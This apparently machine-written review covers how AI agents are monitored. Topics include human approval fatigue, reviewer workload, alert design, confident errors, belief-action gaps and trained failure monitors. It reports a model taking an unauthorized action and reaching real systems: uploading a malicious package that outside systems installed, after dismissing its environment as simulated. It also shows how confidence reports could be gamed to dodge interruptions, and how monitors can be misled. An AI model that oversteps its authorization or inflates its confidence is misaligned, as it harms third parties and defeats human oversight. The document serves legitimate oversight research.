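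Testers may have missed the commands because they stopped paying attention after many harmless requests (*alarm fatigue*) or because they trusted the agent, which is usually right (*overreliance*). The drop during the session fits fatigue, although testers who click through quickly may also reach 50 requests sooner. Fatigue can't explain all the misses, because testers missed about five commands in six even early in a session.

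The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. In a blog post on the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior, but notes that the automated check still missed 11% and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions.

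Even a good monitor achieves little if people do a bad job of reviewing the actions it escalates. If a monitor escalates 70% of dangerous actions and reviewers refuse 13.6% of those, together they stop fewer than 10% of dangerous actions.

### How much work reviewing takes

An operator with 10,000 runs a day who escalates 10% of them has 1,000 cases to review. At three minutes each, that is 50 person-hours a day, or about nine people who each review for six hours.

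Reviewers also have to be on duty when alerts arrive. If 1,000 cases are spread evenly over 24 hours, they keep 2.1 reviewers busy on average, so two would fall steadily behind. With three, a standard queueing formula for alerts that arrive at random gives an average wait of about 1.6 minutes across all alerts, nearly half of which have to wait. A fourth reviewer cuts the average to about 20 seconds. Keeping three reviewers on duty around the clock means paying for 72 hours a day for 50 hours of work.

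Asking about individual actions takes far more time. If each run has 20 actions, approving them all takes 200,000 requests and 10,000 person-hours a day. Anthropic's usage study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, asking only before irreversible actions would take 1,600 requests and 80 person-hours a day.

The cost of catching a problem depends on both the monitor and the reviewer. Suppose each review takes three minutes and costs $3, at $60 an hour, and one alert in five is genuine. Each problem caught then costs about $17 if reviewers recognize 90% of the genuine alerts, and about $110 if they recognize 13.6%.

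An operator can also start from the staff time available. Ten hours a day is enough to review 200 runs, or 2% of the total. These should be the runs where a person's review has the highest intervention advantage.

### What an alert should show

A reviewer can't judge an action from the agent's conclusion alone. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes what is lost when one component passes a search result to another. The receiving component gets the query, the results and the answer, but no indication that the agent was unsure of the query, that the sources conflicted, or that the answer depended on one weak source. A person who receives an alert has the same problem, even if the alert includes a confidence score.

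For the job on the cluster, a useful alert would quote the user's request to cancel "my job" and give the name, owner and running time of the job the agent plans to delete. It would explain that the agent chose this job because its name was similar, and list the other jobs that might fit. It would also state that the deletion is permanent and what will happen if nobody replies.

An alert should quote the user's request next to the actual effect of the action, because permission is hard to judge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automated check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't mentioned overwriting the project's history. If the agent is about to run a script it wrote, the reviewer needs to see what the script does, not just its name.

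The person should probably see the agent's justification last, if at all. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. The check performed worse when the company added them along with the results of tool calls. People may be just as easy to persuade, but that test involved a model.

The form of the question may matter too. KnowNo asks a person to choose between actions, which takes at least some thought, while a person can answer a permission request with just a click. The higher rejection rate for plans than for commands is consistent with this, although users may have had better reasons to change the plans. An experiment that showed reviewers the same dangerous action in both forms would help settle this.

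### Actions that always need approval

The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that uncertainty that is acceptable before a reversible action may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. This is one reason for the capability gating described earlier. Another is that an agent can be sure a payment is correct without having the authority to make it.

The default rules in Anthropic's automated check are a practical starting point for a list of actions to check. They cover actions that destroy data or send it outside the organization, weaken security or monitoring, use credentials or code that the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass reviews and affect other people's work. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review and reverse the edits.

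When the check blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask a person. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the process. This trigger doesn't measure the agent's uncertainty, so it also works when the agent is confident. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

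Teams of agents make it harder to tell what a person has approved. When a lead agent delegates work, its instructions appear to the next agent to be a request from the user. A vague request to tidy up old files could reach the second agent as an explicit order to delete a folder. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the lead agent hands it over, while it can still be compared with the user's original words. It checks again when the work comes back, because the second agent may have read malicious instructions while working. An approval request from any agent in a team should show both what the user originally asked for and the order the agent received.

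## Errors that agents make with confidence

An uncertainty monitor fires only when the agent is unsure. If the agent stays confident in 40 of 100 failing runs, the monitor misses those 40 and no reviewer sees them. Even in the detective game, where live monitoring worked well, about a fifth of games failed without triggering the monitor.

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, measured confident errors in a chess variant. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, and each side can secretly transfer royal status to another piece. On every turn, a single model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. The game software logged which piece was actually royal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal, and only one of them was. A rule that let the agent act alone when its confidence was at least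 50% would have approved all 62 captures.

| Model | Captures rated 50% or higher | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, larger output limit | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 |

Most of these samples are tiny. The task was also close to impossible, since no predictor that Joshi tried reliably beat assigning equal probabilities once royal status could move. Wrong guesses were therefore understandable, but the model should not have been so confident in them. A wrong belief didn't always lose the game. In one game, the model gave two pieces a 70% and a 20% chance of being royal, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the third piece was royal.

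### False premises and shared mistakes

An agent can reason correctly from false information it has read. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, a 2026 paper, gave models fabricated evidence and asked about outcomes they could not know. With a full panel of evidence, the models committed to an answer 48 percentage points more often than without one. Their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%, so a monitor reading them would hardly have detected the panel's effect. The probabilities also became worse at ranking answers, with AUROC falling from 0.417 to 0.346.

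An agent may keep a false belief even after observing evidence against it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studied this problem in agents' beliefs about their surroundings. When the researchers corrected the beliefs by hand, the agents succeeded much more often, so they could reason well enough from the right facts. In a related result, *From Evidence to Action* found that agents built from ten combinations of model and agent software assessed proposed actions well in fixed cases but did worse when they had to investigate and act themselves.

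A model may also have learned a wrong fact in training. It will then tend to repeat that fact in every sample, and agents built on the same model can agree on the same wrong answer. *GraphACM* (2026), which measures how consistently an agent acts, warns against using consistency alone to authorize consequential actions.

Some wrong results look like right ones. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) examined agents that write queries for medical databases. Average token entropy scored only 0.565 at separating correct from incorrect work by GPT-4o-mini. A monitor trained on whole runs scored 0.92 on the two agents whose failures were full of execution errors and hasty fabrications, but 0.76 on GPT-4o, whose rare failures resembled its successes. The paper suggests that the signal may fade as agents improve. Capability doesn't fully explain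 the differences, though, because the monitor's lowest score, 0.71, was for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, which wandered through very long runs.

### Actions that don't follow from beliefs

Even an accurate statement of belief is a poor trigger if the agent doesn't act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measure the mismatch as

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

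with both values calculated from the agent's own belief. Suppose an agent believes with 80% probability that the exit is on the left, and finding the exit is worth 1. Going left is worth 0.8 and going right 0.2. If it goes right, the gap is 0.6.

One study tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Classifiers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations, and a second method inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. Reasoning before acting reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, but the entropy of the estimated beliefs rose from 1.49 to 2.09. An uncertainty monitor would have flagged that rise as a problem. Some of the rise may come from the measurement, because the classifiers identified the agent's exact location 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% afterwards.

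In three of the failures, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported in a separate query that the way was blocked. The model's preferred action typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, and in the final quarter it gave that action an average probability of 92%, so a monitor that reads action probabilities only at the end mostly captures a decision the model has already made. Those probabilities can still be useful. In the earlier experiment with help from a stronger model, entropy measured on the action worked better than entropy measured on the reasoning.

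Games with hidden information show the same gap. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open models in matrix games against a fixed opponent, and in a poker variant and a social deduction game with several agents. Beliefs decoded from activations were more accurate than the models' own reports in four of five comparisons. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), models playing a simple form of poker stated beliefs that were better calibrated than assigning equal probability to every possibility. Across the card games, however, their actions agreed with those beliefs at rates close to chance: 0.19 above it for Qwen, 0.17 above for Mistral and 0.04 below for OLMo.

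Models also act against their stated confidence in tasks without hidden opponents. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often bet against beliefs they had stated with high confidence. They also frequently didn't use a tool that guaranteed the right answer, even when they had almost no confidence in their own. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe.

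Other results are more encouraging. The models in the work-contract experiment described earlier made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions revealed more about the true diagnosis than the stated probabilities alone, so the probabilities left out some of what the models knew, but for the strongest models the difference was small. The gap between stated confidence and action therefore varies between tasks and models, and an operator has to measure it for the agent in question. Where the gap exists, the agent's actions contain information that its confidence score lacks.

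In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to connect an agent's beliefs to its actions by design. One model writes beliefs as separate claims with certainty labels, and another chooses actions from that summary. Training made the beliefs better calibrated as a run went on. But as Joshi points out, the method doesn't score beliefs against the actions they lead to, so it doesn't measure divergence between the two.

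### Models that discounted signs of a real network

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Each run involved a single model instance.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to separate instances of the same model. They judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, so the model could recognize the evidence outside the context of the run. During the run, however, the model clearly concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real for about 1% of its actions. For 72%,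 it described the results as part of a simulation, and for the rest it ignored the question.

The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to the upload, then fell to almost zero by the time it published the package. At one point the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1–2%.

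Changing the evidence affected what the model wrote more than what it did. Just before the model committed to the upload, clearer signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the out-of-bounds action in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route in every replay.

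Analysis of the model's activations weakly suggested doubts that its text didn't express. Signals for words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6% of positions where the model called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic considers this inconclusive. None of these measurements came from an uncertainty monitor, so the incident doesn't show whether one would have raised an alert.

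Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, misjudged what the user wanted. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. In replays that included clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents don't show whether an uncertainty monitor would miss an agent with a goal of its own.

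### What training can do to the signal

There is evidence that training can inflate stated confidence. Joshi cites work by Leng and colleagues showing that the reward models used in training on human preferences give higher scores to confident answers regardless of their quality. Joshi suggests this may have caused the chess results but didn't test it.

In *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (2026), Schwarz describes forecasting agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, that were too cautious, and suggests that training against overconfidence could be the cause. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) trained tool-using agents to be better calibrated, and the improvement carried over from local practice environments to the noisier web and to mathematics.

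The worry about interruptions is more speculative. Suppose a developer trains an agent to state its chance of success p, with a penalty of (p − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p = q, so honesty is the best policy. Now suppose the monitor interrupts every run with a stated confidence below 80%, and each interruption costs the agent another 0.1. With a true chance of 60%, an honest answer costs 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34, while an answer of 80% costs only 0.28. Training would then favour stating 80% for every run with a true chance between about 48% and 80%, and the monitor could no longer tell those runs apart.

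This calculation shows an incentive, but not that any agent has learned to respond to it. The incidents weakly suggest that stated beliefs depend on who will read them. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question included a promise of privacy and in 13% otherwise, which Anthropic describes as not a large difference. Anthropic found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning. The behaviour didn't become more common over the training runs it examined, and adding more alignment exercises reduced it. A developer can avoid the incentive in the example by leaving the monitor's alarms out of the reward, and should recalibrate the monitor after any retraining.

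### Monitors that read what agents do

A monitor can look for the mistake itself in the agent's messages, tool calls and results. AgentForesight, the step-by-step monitor for teams of agents described earlier, learned to do this from about 2,300 runs. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on pairs of logs that differed by one step. It had to answer "continue" when the log ended just before the decisive error and raise an alarm when the log included the error. In a second stage, they rewarded it for naming the right step and agent.

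In one run, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the correct answer was Bolton, and the managing agent accepted it. The trained monitor attributed the error to the search agent, while Gemini 3 Flash attributed it to the manager's earlier plan. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the whole run and flagged no error.

The table compares monitors built on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The scores, out of 100, measure how well each monitor identifies the exact step of the error.

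| Monitor | Maths | Coding | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (average token surprise) | 2.3 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 14.1 |
| Reading the log, no extra training | 10.4 | 38.2 | 14.0 | 21.1 |
| Reading the log, trained | 77.4 | 78.9 | 48.7 | 66.4 |

Without training, a monitor that read the log did only modestly better than perplexity, and slightly worse on general tasks. Most of the trained monitor's advantage came from the labeled examples. On an outside benchmark built with different agent systems, it identified the right step 58% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1.

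Step labels can make such monitors look more accurate than they are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) points out that the step labeled decisive is usually the last one, so a rule that needs no model can score well. The accuracy of such rules fell to near chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step. AgentForesight's training data partly avoids this problem because it includes errors that the researchers planted earlier in the run.

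*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on past runs labelled only with their final results. It turns every step into a record of the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. A small neural network reads the records in order and updates its estimate of the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. A language model helps write the program that extracts the records, but scoring a live run requires no language model calls.

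The monitor was tested on recorded runs from four benchmarks of web, customer-service, skill-based and command-line tasks. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, it caught 56% to 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. Its precision averaged over all levels of recall was 12 to 22 points higher than the best alternative's. None of the alternatives used the agent's own uncertainty, so the comparison isn't evidence that monitoring an agent's behaviour works better than monitoring its confidence. Some of the monitor's accuracy may come from recognizing hard tasks, as with other monitors trained on final results.

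PrefixGuard can also summarize runs as paths through a small set of states, which helps people see where the runs diverged. In one phone-support task, two runs began with the same diagnosis. The successful agent then checked the network mode and fixed the fault, while the failing one kept repeating repairs without changing that setting. The researchers also used these summaries to help check whether retail agents followed five rules, and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. A monitor trained only to predict the final result is not trained to detect such violations.

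A content monitor's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The automated check from its coding agent would have blocked two of them. New monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation can repeat the agent's false premise, so it should also evaluate the actions and tool results separately.

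Finding an error doesn't settle whether to interrupt, because the agent may repair the mistake itself. Duan and colleagues built a predictor of whether an agent will do so. It beat the best of the other methods they tested, which included AgentForesight and PrefixGuard, by about 9% in relative terms.

### The case for keeping uncertainty signals

Uncertainty signals take little compute, but so does PrefixGuard, so their advantage is that they need less preparation. AgentForesight needed thousands of labeled runs, and the monitor for medical queries needs a new set of runs for each agent. An uncertainty score is available from the first run, although choosing a reliable threshold still takes past runs with known results.

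Monitoring uncertainty also requires little knowledge of the task. Entropy is calculated the same way for a database query, a web search or a travel booking, whereas a monitor that reads the query has to judge whether it is right. But a high reading means different things in different tasks, so this advantage is smaller than it looks.

The third argument is that uncertainty catches failures that content monitors miss. An agent may hesitate between two customers with the same name before it has done anything wrong, when its log contains nothing for a content monitor to flag. Tests of combined scores offer some support. Ma and colleagues tested TRACER, which adds repetition and mismatched tool results to token surprise, and found that its average AUROC was 3 to 5 points higher than that of entropy alone for three open models. However, the argument depends on how much entropy adds to behavioural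 signals, and this comparison only measures how much those signals add to entropy.

How much an uncertainty monitor adds to a content monitor depends on how much their catches overlap. Suppose the content monitor catches 60 of 100 failing runs and the uncertainty monitor catches 40. If their catches are independent, together they find about 76, but if the 40 are all among the 60, the uncertainty monitor adds nothing. If each also flags 5% of successful runs, the pair may flag up to 10%. To test whether the pair is better, an operator can take recorded runs, loosen the content monitor's threshold until it alone flags as many successful runs as the pair does, and compare how many failing runs each option catches.
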